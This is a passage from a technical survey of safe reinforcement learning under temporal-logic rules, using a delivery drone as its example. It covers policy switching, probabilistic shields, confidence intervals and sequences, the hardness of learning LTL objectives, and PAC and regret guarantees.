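One divided by the left side is a likelihood ratio. It divides the probability of the observed results, averaged over all possible rates, by their probability under q. If q is the true rate, the expected value of this ratio stays at 1 however long the trials continue, so by Ville's inequality the ratio has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. For 95 successes in 100 trials, the lowest rate not ruled out is 0.821, compared with 0.861 for the Wilson bound. At p = 0.7, the share of free episodes falls from 18.7 to 14.7 percent. Howard and colleagues find that their intervals are less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

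This bound covers one starting cell. To cover all 64 at once with 99 percent confidence, the designer can replace 0.01 with 0.01/64, which lowers the bound further.

Training ends after a set number of episodes, but a confidence sequence also covers looks at the data that would come later. In *Confidence Horizons*, Mathis and Waudby-Smith (2026) construct narrower bounds that cover every look between trial m and trial Δm, where the designer chooses m and Δ in advance. The switching method needs only their one-sided version. But the bounds are valid only in the limit as m grows, so they don't give an exact guarantee after, for example, the first 100 trials.

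The designer may not need an estimate, because the program can use the lower bound calculated before training as ℓ. In the earlier comparison, the recursion gave a lower bound of 0.798 for a robot at the base. At p = 0.7, the fallback policy would have to run in 88 percent of episodes that start there, and the guarantee would not need a confidence level, provided the slip bound is correct. Data from training would be useful only if they gave a higher bound.

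### Late parcels and collisions

As with the random choice between a calm and a windy route, the guarantee applies only before the draw. After the draw, the program has already determined whether the drone has any protection in this episode. This difference may not matter for late parcels. If each late parcel costs the owner one refund, the total bill depends on how many arrive late, not on which flights carried them.

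Suppose instead that the drone must stay out of the airspace above a playground, and the best place to monitor happens to be there. A well-trained learner flies over the playground in nearly every free episode. At p = 0.7, with 19 percent of episodes free, it can make about 190 of these flights in 1,000 episodes without violating the guarantee. A higher p makes the flights rarer, since the share of free episodes can't exceed 1 − p, but it doesn't make any of them safer. If a crash destroys the drone, successful deliveries in other episodes don't make up for it.

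*Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studies a similar problem, where the agent's expected reward must stay above a threshold. They want this to hold in every episode, because a robot shouldn't damage itself while it learns to walk. One of their algorithms, EpsMix, chooses at random between a safe baseline policy and a learning policy before each episode. They concede that the chosen policy's expected reward may fall below the threshold. Their other algorithm, StepMix, can mix the two policies at every step, so the learning policy doesn't have to control a whole episode alone. Mixing at every step would need a new proof for the delivery rule, because the fallback policy's reliability r applies when that policy controls the drone until the delivery is complete.

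The early draw does have one practical use. An operator who knows the next flight is unprotected can clear the area or have a pilot ready to take over.

### Results on the grid

Lin and colleagues compared the method with the 2021 algorithm on the delivery task. They trained each method in ten runs of 1,000 episodes, with a learning rate of 0.1, a discount factor of 0.95 and z = 2.58. They set the slip bound ε to either 0.1, the drone's true slip rate, or 0.2.

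| Required probability p | Slip bound ε | Higher reward | Higher satisfaction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | Switching method | 2021 algorithm |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | Switching method | 2021 algorithm |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | Switching method | 2021 algorithm |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | Switching method | 2021 algorithm |

The switching method's satisfaction rate stayed close to the required probability, while the 2021 algorithm satisfied the constraint more often than required. Both collected less reward when p was higher. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 made the 2021 algorithm more cautious and reduced its reward, because ε determines which actions it deletes. The switching method barely changed, because its fallback policy depends only on which result of each action is the likely one, and on this grid that is the same for both values of ε. A larger ε can still matter before training, because it lowers the calculated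 bound that has to reach p.

The short training time favours the method with the smaller table. In 1,000 episodes, the drone takes 62,000 steps. That is about 970 steps for each of the 64 cells, but only six or seven for each state in the time-product MDP. Aksaray and colleagues had trained the 2021 algorithm for 400 times as many episodes. The comparison therefore shows that switching earns more reward early in training, but it doesn't show which method earns more after long training.

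The satisfaction rates are also moving averages over many episodes and ten runs, so they can't show whether a wrong estimate pushed the chance of success below p in particular episodes.

### Two behaviours instead of one

In a further test, Lin and colleagues trained both methods for 40,000 episodes and drew sample flights. The 2021 algorithm learned a single route that made the delivery and passed through high-reward cells, while the switching method learned two behaviours, one for each result of the random draw.

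Such a mixture can miss a good compromise. Suppose the learner earns 100 in a free episode, and a fallback episode earns 40. With r = 0.95 and p = 0.7, the mixture earns at best

0.737 × 40 + 0.263 × 100 = 55.8

per episode. Another policy might monitor valuable cells on the way to each delivery point, earn 80 and still deliver with probability 0.9. The switching method never finds it, because the fallback policy ignores reward until the delivery is complete and the learner ignores the delivery.

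A policy that switches between simpler ones can still be optimal. Xuan and Wang (2025), in *How hard is it to solve constrained sc-LTL planning problems?*, show this for planning problems in which temporal logic formulas define both the objective and the constraint, using simpler policies that are each built for a single formula. Lin and colleagues, however, fix the fallback policy before training and prove nothing about how much reward the mixture earns. More training improves what the drone does in free episodes and after a delivery, but its route with the parcel on board in fallback episodes never gets better at collecting reward.

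## What can be promised when the probabilities are estimated during training?

The switching method estimates one number for each starting state, the reliability of the fallback policy. A shield needs far more information, because it has to predict where each action can lead. A drone can measure transition probabilities by flying, but it then has to try actions before there is enough data for any shield to check their safety.

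Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid this circularity by using a simulator. Before training, they draw between 10 and 20,000 samples for every state and action, build an interval MDP from them and compute a risk-budget shield for the worst case. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy that obeys the shield satisfies the rule with at least the required probability, both during and after training. Their experiments used a joint confidence level of 95 percent for all the intervals.

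Shields that treat the observed frequencies as the true probabilities often fell short of the required probability with small and moderate samples, while the interval shields met it. These results come from only 15 evaluation episodes in each of three runs, so the proof is stronger evidence for the interval shields than the measurements are. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave such wide intervals that no shield could meet the requirement.

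Crashes in a simulator cost nothing. A designer without one has to get the samples from real flights.

### From counts to intervals

Suppose the drone has tried to fly east from a certain cell n times and reached the next cell m times. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the frequency m/n is likely to be from the true probability Δ:

Pr( |m/n − Δ| ≥ η ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nη²).

The interval from m/n − η to m/n + η therefore misses Δ with a probability of at most 2 exp(−2nη²).

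The shield relies on many such intervals at once. By the union bound, the chance that at least one is wrong is no higher than the sum of the individual chances. If M transitions are uncertain and the designer accepts a total error of δ, each interval can have an error of δ/M. Setting 2 exp(−2nη²) equal to δ/M gives the number of visits:

n = ln(2M/δ) / (2η²).

With 1,000 uncertain transitions, a total error of 0.1 and a half-width η of 0.05, this is 9.90/0.005, or about 1,980 visits to each state-action pair.

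| Uncertain transitions | Total error | Half-width | Visits to each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 1,980 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2,440 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 2,440 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.025 | 7,920 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 49,500 |

Raising the confidence takes few extra visits, but halving the interval's width takes four times as many visits in total. A half-width of 0.05 can be too wide to be useful. For the drone that starts eight cells from its target with ten steps left, if it slipped in 10 percent of its test moves, the designer has to allow for a slip probability of 0.15, which lowers the slip-counting bound from 0.736 to 0.544. Reaching p = 0.7 requires a half-width of about 0.009, which takes about 61,000 visits at the same error per transition. The Clopper–Pearson interval, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use, is narrower for probabilities near 0 or 1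 and would need roughly 18,000 visits.

Dangerous actions make the problem worse. If an action breaks the rule one time in five, 1,980 attempts cause about 396 violations. A shield that assumes the worst case prevents these violations by blocking the action, since the interval for an untried action runs from nearly 0 to 1. But it blocks harmless untried actions for the same reason, so the drone never collects the data that would show they are safe.

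These counts assume that the designer knows the transition graph. Without that knowledge, a result the drone has never seen might still be possible. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues handle this case by assuming a minimum probability for every possible transition. Once the lower bounds on the probabilities of the observed results add up to more than one minus this minimum, the remaining probability is too small for any other result.

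### Updating the intervals

The total error of 0.1 applies to a single set of intervals, each calculated after a number of visits chosen in advance. Recalculating the intervals throughout training causes the same problem as repeatedly re-estimating the fallback policy, but for hundreds or thousands of intervals. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) proves that for the usual types of interval, including Hoeffding and Clopper–Pearson, there are transition probabilities that the interval is certain to miss at some point if the updates never stop. It identifies the mistake of recalculating such intervals in most earlier work that repeatedly estimates an MDP from samples. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues takes its estimators from one of the affected papers, by Suilen and colleagues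 (2022).

The simplest fix is to divide the allowed error probability among visit counts chosen in advance. If the program updates an interval only when the visits to that state-action pair reach one of ten chosen counts, each update can have a tenth of the allowed error probability. A half-width of 0.05 then requires about 2,440 visits instead of 1,980.

The schedule should depend on visits to the pair, not on the number of training episodes. If the drone stops using an action after a few unlucky results, the pair's visit count at episode 1,000 depends on those results, so a bound for a fixed number of visits no longer applies.

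Confidence sequences allow an update after every visit. Kueffner and colleagues divide the total error among the state-action pairs and run a separate sequence for each. Their most efficient version directly bounds the average value of the next states, which is what the backward recursion needs, instead of estimating the individual probabilities. They report that their tool needed 50 times fewer samples on average than the previous state of the art. But they let the agent explore unsafe states freely, so their work fixes the statistical problem without making the data collection safe.

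### A shield that changes during training

Brorholt and colleagues combine data collection, shielding and learning in one loop. The agent starts with the transition graph but no data. It trains with Q-learning, counts the result of every action and, by default, recalculates the model and the shield every 1,000 episodes. The shield is the memoryless one described earlier. It requires a safety probability of 0.95 over the next 100 steps, and its fallback rule allows actions within 0.01 of the safest.

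They compare three ways of turning counts into a model:

- MAP (maximum a posteriori) gives a single estimate for each transition. With their settings, it adds nine imaginary observations of every possible result to the real ones.
- PAC (probably approximately correct) uses Hoeffding intervals and a union bound. It is the only one of the three with a statistical guarantee for a finite amount of data.
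- LUI (linearly updating intervals) starts from a prior interval and narrows it as data come in. It behaves as if the prior were worth five to ten observations, and uses the smaller number when the data contradict the current interval.

The difference is large for an action with two possible results that succeeds in 80 percent of its trials. The PAC row uses 1,000 uncertain transitions and a total error of 0.1. The LUI row uses a prior interval from nearly 0 to nearly 1 and a single update.

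| Estimator | 8 successes in 10 | 80 in 100 | 800 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.607 | 0.754 | 0.795 |
| PAC | 0.096 to 1 | 0.577 to 1 | 0.730 to 0.870 |
| LUI | 0.400 to 0.900 | 0.727 to 0.818 | 0.792 to 0.802 |

After 1,000 trials, the LUI interval is only 0.01 wide, although chance alone typically moves the observed frequency by more than that. If the true probability is 0.8, the interval contains it only about a third of the time. LUI lets the agent explore sooner because it understates the uncertainty.

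The designer can also choose which probabilities within an interval the shield uses. A robust shield uses the worst case, and an optimistic shield uses the best case. If an action's risk lies between 10 and 30 percent and the limit is 20 percent, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

The robust shield can allow every action at the start. If every action in a state has a worst case of near-certain failure, all of them are within 0.01 of the safest, so the shield's fallback rule allows them all. In the experiments, the robust and MAP shields mostly used this rule until the first update.

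### Random actions bypass the shield

Brorholt and colleagues found that a conservative shield could permanently keep the agent out of large parts of the environment, including safe ones. They therefore let the agent explore outside the shield by choosing a random action with probability 0.05 at each step, from the full set that includes actions the shield blocks.

For this reason, the shield can't limit the probability of a violation during training, even with exact transition probabilities. In a 100-step episode, the agent makes at least one such random choice with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4 percent. If one of four actions breaks the rule at every step, the random choices alone cause a violation with probability 0.0125 per step, and about 72 percent of 100-step episodes break the rule.

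Brorholt and colleagues don't claim such a limit. They aim for few violations during training and accept that some may be unavoidable. When they restricted the random choices to actions the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying anything new after the shield found one acceptable route. This made no significant difference to the reward in some environments, but in two others the agent missed better routes.

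### What happened in the experiments

The experiments cover five environments with 202 to 2,000 states. Brorholt and colleagues tested 21 configurations and ran each 100 times. In the aircraft environment, the agent must keep its distance from another plane that changes altitude at random. In antlion, an ant must walk around a predator and may slip towards it. Sinkholes has several goals and several holes. In crossroads, the agent chooses between two roads at the start. In gravity, it earns rewards at checkpoints near a gravity well.

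In most environments, the agent with the adaptive shield committed about as many violations during training as one whose shield used the true probabilities. Without a shield, the agent was generally less safe, especially in crossroads and gravity, despite a large penalty for violations. The first update to the shield often reduced the reward for a while, because the agent had adapted to the old shield and now had different actions available.

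The length of the lookahead mattered a great deal in crossroads, which Brorholt and colleagues designed to show deferred risk. Each road takes 100 steps. One is safe, and the other gives more reward but may end in an unsafe state. The table shows the final policy's reward and its probability of an unsafe episode, which a model checker computed after training.

| Lookahead in steps | Crossroads, reward | Crossroads, unsafe episodes | Gravity, reward | Gravity, unsafe episodes |
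|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 24.61 | 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 22.16 | 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 | 40.1% | 13.55 | 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 8.27 | 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 | 0.0% | 1.24 | 1.5% |

With a lookahead of up to 75 steps, the shield lets the agent take the risky road because too little of the danger falls within the lookahead. By the time the danger does, the agent can't change roads. A lookahead of 100 steps covers the whole risky road, and the agent takes the safe road. For a rule with a deadline, the designer can avoid this problem by setting the lookahead to the number of steps left in the episode.

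In the aircraft task, a longer lookahead couldn't help because an episode ends after 20 steps. The final policy was unsafe in 8.3 percent of episodes, although the shield's normal limit is 5 percent. The other plane's random movements are hard to learn, and the shield mostly used its fallback rule, which has no fixed limit on risk.

### Why the robust shield was sometimes less safe

In the aircraft case, a shield that assumes the worst was not always safer than one that assumes the best. Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent settles on an imperfect route early and visits it often, which narrows that route's intervals. Other routes keep wide intervals and look worse, so the shield forces the agent to stay on the familiar route.

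An invented example shows how this happens. Two routes are open to the agent, and the shield requires a 0.95 chance of staying safe.

| Route | True chance of staying safe | Interval from the data |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 0.92 | 0.91 to 0.93 |
| Seldom tried | 0.99 | 0.60 to 1 |

The robust shield compares 0.91 for the familiar route with 0.60 for the other. Neither reaches 0.95, so the fallback rule applies and allows only the familiar route, which is the more dangerous one. The optimistic shield compares 0.93 for the familiar route with 1 for the other, and allows only the other. If that route had been dangerous, the agent would have found out by failing on it.

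The timing of updates can have a similar effect. In aircraft, the final policy was unsafe in 12.9 percent of episodes with updates every 250 episodes, compared with 7.0 percent with updates every 2,000. In gravity, the same change raised the unsafe share from 0.0 to 8.2 percent and the reward from −2.32 to 12.92. No update interval was best in all five environments.

The fallback rule allows the familiar route in the example only because it has to allow something. If the agent also had a fallback policy that met the 0.95 requirement, a robust shield could enforce that policy and reject both routes. A worst-case reading therefore gives a guarantee only if the agent has a sufficiently safe option from the start.

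### Safe padding

Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening addressed the same problem in *Cautious Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (2020), with an agent that observes the area around it and estimates from experience where its moves lead. An adaptive "safe padding" keeps the agent away from actions that seem too likely to end in an unsafe state nearby. The padding changes with the estimates, so the agent can go closer to a danger once it can predict its own movements better.

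*Safe and Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logical Constraints* (Hasanbeig, 2020) gives two reasons for this approach. Many exploration methods tolerate visits to unsafe states, but most physical machines would break before they had learned anything useful. Other methods assume that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, which isn't true of a drone that has crashed.

The theoretical guarantees of safe padding cover convergence and the learned policy, which should satisfy the temporal logic formula with the highest possible probability. They don't ensure that the formula is satisfied with a chosen probability p in each episode. Early in training, the padding depends on few observations, so a few lucky moves can make a dangerous action seem safe.

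### Starting from a policy that is already safe

Some recent methods maintain a valid limit in every episode while they learn the probabilities. To do this, they assume that the agent has a safe policy before training. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) studies limits on expected cost when transitions, rewards and costs are unknown. Its algorithm combines optimistic estimates of reward with pessimistic estimates of cost, and with high probability every policy it uses in training respects the limits.

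The guarantee depends on what the designer knows about a strictly safe policy, one whose expected cost is below the limit by some margin.

| What the designer knows | Guarantee during learning |
|---|---|
| A strictly safe policy and its costs | No policy exceeds the limits, with high probability |
| A strictly safe policy but not its costs | The same, after a cautious estimate of the costs |
| Only that such a policy exists | The total excess stays below a constant |

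The last row is consistent with the earlier impossibility argument. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints (2026)* also starts without a known safe policy. It allows violations during exploration and proves that their total size grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

A simple calculation, not the algorithm of Li and colleagues, shows why the margin matters. Suppose p = 0.9 and the fallback policy fails with probability 0.05. Before each episode, the program chooses between the fallback policy and a new policy. If b is an upper bound on the new policy's chance of failure, the program can use the new policy in a share x of episodes as long as

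(1 − x) × 0.05 + x × b ≤ 0.1.

| Upper bound on the new policy's failures | Largest share of episodes |
|---|---|
| 1 (no data) | 5.3% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% |
| 0.2 | 33.3% |
| 0.1 | 100% |

The first row is the switching method, which treats every free episode as a failure. With better data, the program can use the new policy more often and still meet the guarantee. If the fallback policy failed with probability 0.1, there would be no margin, and the agent could never try a policy whose bound was above 0.1.

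*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs (2025)* also switches between a safe policy and learned ones, and proves that with high probability no episode's policy exceeds the limit. *Anytime Safe Reinforcement Learning (2025)* instead controls how many episodes are run before each update. If the current policy appears safe, running enough episodes with it makes the next policy safe with a probability as close to one as the designer likes.

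An agent can sometimes learn about a place without going there. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) considers a rover that starts in a known safe area but doesn't know which other terrain is safe. It does know how quickly safety can change with distance. Suppose a cell is safe if its safety score is at least 0, the score changes by at most 0.2 per cell, and measurements show that the rover's cell scores at least 0.7. Then every cell up to three cells away scores at least 0.1. The rover may enter one of these cells if it can also get there and back through safe cells.

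The intervals all hold simultaneously at all times, so with a chosen probability the rover never enters an unsafe state. It never did in tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data. But the method assumes that each action has a single, known result, so it would not cover a drone in gusty wind, where the result of an action is unknown.

### Applying this to the delivery rule

The delivery rule can use the same mixture. Before training, the designer's slip bound shows that the fallback policy meets p with a margin. During training, the program counts transitions and maintains probability intervals that are valid at every visit count. Between episodes, it evaluates the new policy on the interval MDP. The result is a lower bound on the policy's true performance whenever the intervals contain the true probabilities (*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs*, 2026), and b is one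 minus this bound.

The program has to evaluate the policy for the whole episode and keep it fixed until the episode ends. The policy has to include any random exploration, so that the calculation accounts for the risk of exploring. Under these conditions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every mixture the drone uses in training satisfies the rule with probability at least p. The free episodes supply data about exactly the moves the new policy makes, so the program doesn't need precise intervals for the rest of the grid.

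The designer can also combine the two probabilities into one, since the chance of satisfying the rule in any given episode is at least (1 − δ) × p. With δ = 0.1 and p = 0.9, this is only 0.81. Setting δ = 0.01 and requiring p = 0.91 in the program raises it to 0.901, and the smaller δ increases the number of visits needed for a given interval width by less than a quarter.

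## Do the guarantees extend to rules without a deadline?

After 62 steps the delivery drone has either kept its rule or broken it, and the backward recursion starts from that last step. A surveillance drone may have to follow rules such as "never fly over the playground" and "keep returning to base" for as long as it operates, so the recursion would have no last step to start from.

### What a finite run can settle

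One flight over the playground permanently breaks the first rule, but no finite run fulfils it, because the drone could still break it on the next step. A finite run can neither fulfil nor break "keep returning to base", because a drone that has just landed may never come back, and one that has been away for a year may return tomorrow and every day after that.

| Rule | Can a finite run break it? | Can a finite run fulfil it? |
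|---|---|---|
| Reach the base within 20 steps | Yes | Yes |
| Never fly over the playground | Yes | No |
| Eventually reach the base | No | Yes |
| Keep returning to base | No | No |

A bound on violations during training means something different for a safety rule ("never do X") than for a recurrence rule ("keep returning to Y").

For a safety rule, the risk budget works without a deadline because its bound holds for any number of steps, but it can be difficult to find a policy that fits the budget. Suppose a gust can carry the drone over the playground with probability 0.0001 at every step, whatever the drone does. The drone stays clear for 1,000 steps with probability 0.905 and for 100,000 steps with probability 0.00005, and it eventually breaks the rule. In a finite MDP, a drone can keep a safety rule forever with positive probability only if it can reach a haven, a set of states in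 which some policy has no risk of breaking the rule. Cells far from the playground form a haven if the drone can always fly back before a second gust carries it further.

A recurrence rule is harder to break, because the drone can violate it in a finite training period only by ending up somewhere from which it can't return. During training, the rule therefore amounts to a safety rule against entering such places.

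A rule without a deadline can be easier to keep than the same rule with one. If a drone that must return repeatedly gets back within 50 steps with probability 0.999 each time, it has only a 0.368 probability of making 1,000 punctual returns in a row, and it will eventually be late. Without the deadline, the drone will keep returning forever with probability one if, wherever it is, it has at least some fixed positive chance of getting back in the next 50 steps.

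### What a reset changes

Most training programs reset the agent to its starting point after each episode, so a safety rule applies to each episode separately. In the gust example, the drone meets a requirement of p = 0.9 in every 1,000-step episode, but if it runs in service without resets, its chance of never flying over the playground is zero. A designer who wants the guarantee to cover service has to calculate the risk over a run that never ends.

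A reset ends the episode before anyone can tell whether the drone would have kept a recurrence rule, so the episode is neither a success nor a failure. A bound can therefore apply only to the policy's satisfaction probability, which is the probability that the rule would hold if the drone followed its current policy forever.

Resets also limit the harm from traps, because a drone that falls into one loses only the rest of the episode before starting again. Without resets, the drone would learn nothing more after falling into a trap, and the required probability would apply once, to its whole operating life.

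### An automaton for endless runs

An automaton for a rule with a deadline accepts a run as soon as the run reaches an accepting state. A Büchi automaton reads endless runs and accepts those that visit accepting states infinitely often.

An automaton with three states can track the rule "keep visiting both A and B". The states are "A next", "B next" and "round complete", and only "round complete" is accepting. The automaton starts in "A next", moves to "B next" when the drone is at A, and moves to "round complete" when the drone is at B. On the following step it starts a new round. If the drone keeps alternating between A and B, the automaton reaches "round complete" again and again. If the drone keeps visiting A but stops visiting B after three visits, the automaton completes at most three rounds and then stays in "B next" forever.

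In the product MDP, the designer looks for accepting end components. An end component is a set of states and actions such that, using only those actions, the drone never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. It is accepting if it contains an accepting state. Inside an accepting end component, the drone can complete rounds forever with probability one. The best achievable probability of satisfying the rule is therefore the best achievable probability of reaching such a component, so "keep visiting A and B" becomes "eventually reach an accepting end component". Rules such as "eventually stay at A for good" need a Rabin automaton, which can also list states that the run may visit only finitely often.

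Whether a set of states is an end component depends on which states each action can lead to, not on how likely each one is. If even one flight in a million from A to B ends in a trap outside the set, the set is not an end component, because the drone can leave it.

### A jump at probability zero

Suppose the drone has only one route from A to B, and each flight along it ends in the trap with probability q. The drone satisfies the rule as long as it never enters the trap.

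| q | Clear after 62 flights | Clear after 1 million flights | Clear forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99994 | 0.368 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.536 | close to 0 | 0 |

With a limit of 62 flights, a small error in q causes a small error in the satisfaction probability. Without a limit, that probability drops from 1 to 0 as soon as q is positive. A small change can also raise it from 0 to 1. If no attempt to land at the base can succeed, the drone never lands, but if each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance, it eventually lands with probability 1.

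The drone can't determine from data whether q is exactly zero or slightly positive. After a million flights without an accident, an exact upper bound on q at 95 percent confidence is about three in a million. The interval still contains positive values, so the worst-case satisfaction probability is 0. More flights narrow the interval but never exclude every positive value.

### Which rules an agent can learn from finite data

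In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove a theorem based on this jump. They use a standard definition of learning called "probably approximately correct" (PAC). A formula of linear temporal logic is PAC-learnable if a single algorithm can, in every MDP and with probability at least 1 − δ, find a policy whose satisfaction probability is within ε of the best achievable. (Here ε is a tolerance chosen by the designer, not the slip bound.) The number of samples the algorithm needs must grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

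The proof uses two worlds, which can be illustrated with a drone hovering at a fork in thick fog. The drone can try to fly left or right. Each attempt gets through with probability p (which is not the required probability) and otherwise leaves the drone at the fork. In one world, left leads to the base and right leads to a trap. In the other, the two are reversed. The rule is "eventually reach the base", and a drone that always tries the correct direction satisfies it with probability one.

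If all N attempts during training fail, the drone knows nothing about which world it is in. That happens with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. Whatever policy it then settles on, in at least one of the two worlds it has at least an even chance of being wrong. Mixing the directions doesn't help, because a drone that tries both equally often reaches the base with probability only 0.5. To keep the probability of error at δ or below, the learner needs

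½ (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ δ, or N ≥ ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this is 16 attempts if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The two worlds have the same small number of states and actions whatever p is, so no polynomial in those quantities can bound the number of attempts for every p.

A deadline removes the problem. If the drone has only 62 steps and p is one in a million, even the correct direction succeeds with probability about 0.00006. Both directions are then nearly optimal, so the drone doesn't need to identify the correct one.

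Yang and colleagues extend the argument to other formulas by looking for a pattern that the run can repeat any finite number of times without settling whether the formula is true. For "Never fly over the playground", the pattern is circling outside the playground. Circling forever keeps the rule, but the drone can still break it after any number of circles. Yang and colleagues prove that every formula whose truth can depend on the endless run has a pattern like this, and they label the two worlds so that learning the formula is as hard as finding the base.

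A formula is learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning there is a fixed number H such that the first H steps of any run determine whether the run satisfies it. "Stay at A for 100 steps" is finitary, and so is every rule in bounded temporal logic. "Never q", "eventually h", "keep returning to A" and "eventually stay upright forever" are not. This theorem holds even if the learner has a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and action.

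Yang and colleagues also ran several existing learning algorithms on the two worlds and lowered p from 0.1 to 0.001. The number of samples needed to learn a near-optimal policy with probability 0.9 rose steeply as p fell, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop training.

The theorem still holds if the drone knows the transition graph. The two worlds can be changed so that an attempt in the correct direction, if it gets through, reaches the base with probability 0.9 and the trap with probability 0.1, while these probabilities are swapped for the other direction. Both worlds then have the same graph, and the drone still has to get through at least once to learn anything, so the same lower bound applies.

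The theorem concerns learning the best policy from data. It doesn't rule out guaranteeing a safety rule with probability p in every episode if the designer already knows a haven. An agent with no prior knowledge has no guarantee in its first episode, even if the rule has a deadline.

### What extra knowledge makes possible

The positive results assume something that limits how long the learner has to wait before a run reveals its long-term behaviour.

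Fu and Topcu assume a time horizon T long enough that, under the best policy, the chance of reaching an accepting end component within T steps is almost as high as the chance of ever reaching one. The number of samples needed then grows polynomially with T and the size of the MDP. It doesn't depend directly on the size of the automaton, although a more complicated rule may need a larger T. If the designer doesn't know what T to use, Fu and Topcu suggest starting at 1 and increasing it, but the later theorem implies that no such search can establish that T is large enough after a fixed number of samples.

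In their eight-state example, where the rule is to keep returning to one state, they set T to 15 and δ to 0.05.

| Tolerance | Steps until the algorithm stopped | Largest actual shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55,321 | 0.00445 |
| 0.02 | 136,403 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 274,968 | 0 |

At the tolerance of 0.01, the policy was already optimal after 204,468 steps. The algorithm needed another 70,000 to be sure of it.

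*A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs* (Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi, 2023) replaces this horizon with the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it keeps revisiting and never leaves. The recurrence time is the number of steps after which the run has visited every state in such a set twice with probability at least 1 − ε. The algorithm needs an upper bound on this time that holds for every policy that assigns one action to each state.

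The ω-PAC algorithm treats an action as certain to satisfy the rule until it has tried the action k times. Its plans therefore lead toward actions it has tried fewer than k times. It follows each plan for T steps and then starts again, stopping when the current policy can no longer reach such an action within T steps.

They tested it on a small grid with a trap, where the rule was to keep visiting two cells. The product MDP had 12 states and four actions, and the recurrence time was 19. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, their formula requires

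k = ln(2 × 48 / 0.1) / (2 × (0.05 / (12 × 19))²),

or about 71 million trials of each action in each state. The run took about 40 minutes on a computer. In return, the theorem guarantees a policy within 6ε = 0.3 of the best satisfaction probability, with 90 percent confidence. The policies they observed were all optimal, and Perez and colleagues suspect that k is far larger than necessary.

If the designer doesn't know the recurrence time, a lower bound p_min on every positive transition probability is enough in theory. For a product MDP with |S| states, Perez and colleagues prove that

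T ≤ 2|S| × ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|).

On the grid, where p_min is 0.2, the formula gives about 22 billion steps instead of 19 steps. The number is so large because the formula must also hold for an MDP in which the run makes progress only through 12 unlikely moves in a row.

ω-PAC also limits the number of steps during which the agent's policy is poor. On the same grid, with T = 19, the theorem allows about 13 trillion steps with a policy more than 0.45 below the optimum. It sets no limit on falls into the trap, and an untested action that leads there attracts the agent as much as a harmless one.

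### Regret counts poor episodes

Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024), in *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, bound the shortfall during learning as well as the result. If v* is the best achievable satisfaction probability and vₖ is that of the policy in episode k, the regret after K episodes is

R(K) = Σ (v* − vₖ), summed over k = 1, …, K.

An algorithm is regret-free if its average regret per episode, R(K)/K, shrinks to zero as the number of episodes K grows. The paper's algorithm achieves a total regret R(K) of order √K, apart from logarithmic factors, with a chosen confidence. The designer has to know p_min, the smallest nonzero transition probability.

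The core of the method handles rules of the form "reach the goal and avoid the bad states". Before each episode, the program builds an interval MDP from the data and plans using the most favourable probabilities within the intervals. It also sets a deadline long enough that the drone would probably reach the goal if those probabilities were correct. If the drone enters a bad state, the program returns it to the start and continues the same episode.

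For other formulas, the program first has to learn the transition graph. It then computes the graph's end components, treats the accepting ones as the goal and the others as bad states, and runs the core method. The regret bound covers only the steps after the graph is learned.

No term in the sum can be negative, so the regret limits the number of poor episodes. If v* is 0.9 and the designer requires 0.85, each episode below the requirement adds more than 0.05, so there can be at most 20 × R(K) such episodes, though they may all come at the start. Regret also measures the distance from the best policy rather than from perfect compliance. With v* = 0.9, even an agent that uses the best policy from the first episode enters a bad state about 111 times in 1,000 episodes if the episode deadlines leave time for repeated attempts.

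The experiments used a 17-state grid where hitting a wall counted as a violation. Average regret fell very quickly, and the agent found an optimal policy within the first few episodes. The proven bound is much weaker. If no episode lasts more than 20 steps, its largest term falls below 0.1 per episode only after about 38 billion episodes. The experiments also assumed a known graph. The bound for learning the graph contains the factor 1/p_min^(2|S|), which is 10³⁴ for a grid of this size with p_min = 0.1.

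| Method | Needed in advance | What the proof limits | Limit on violations in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Topcu | Time horizon T | Steps until the final policy is near-optimal | None |
| Perez and colleagues | Recurrence time, or p_min | Steps with a poor policy | None |
| Majumdar and colleagues | p_min | Total shortfall over all episodes | None |

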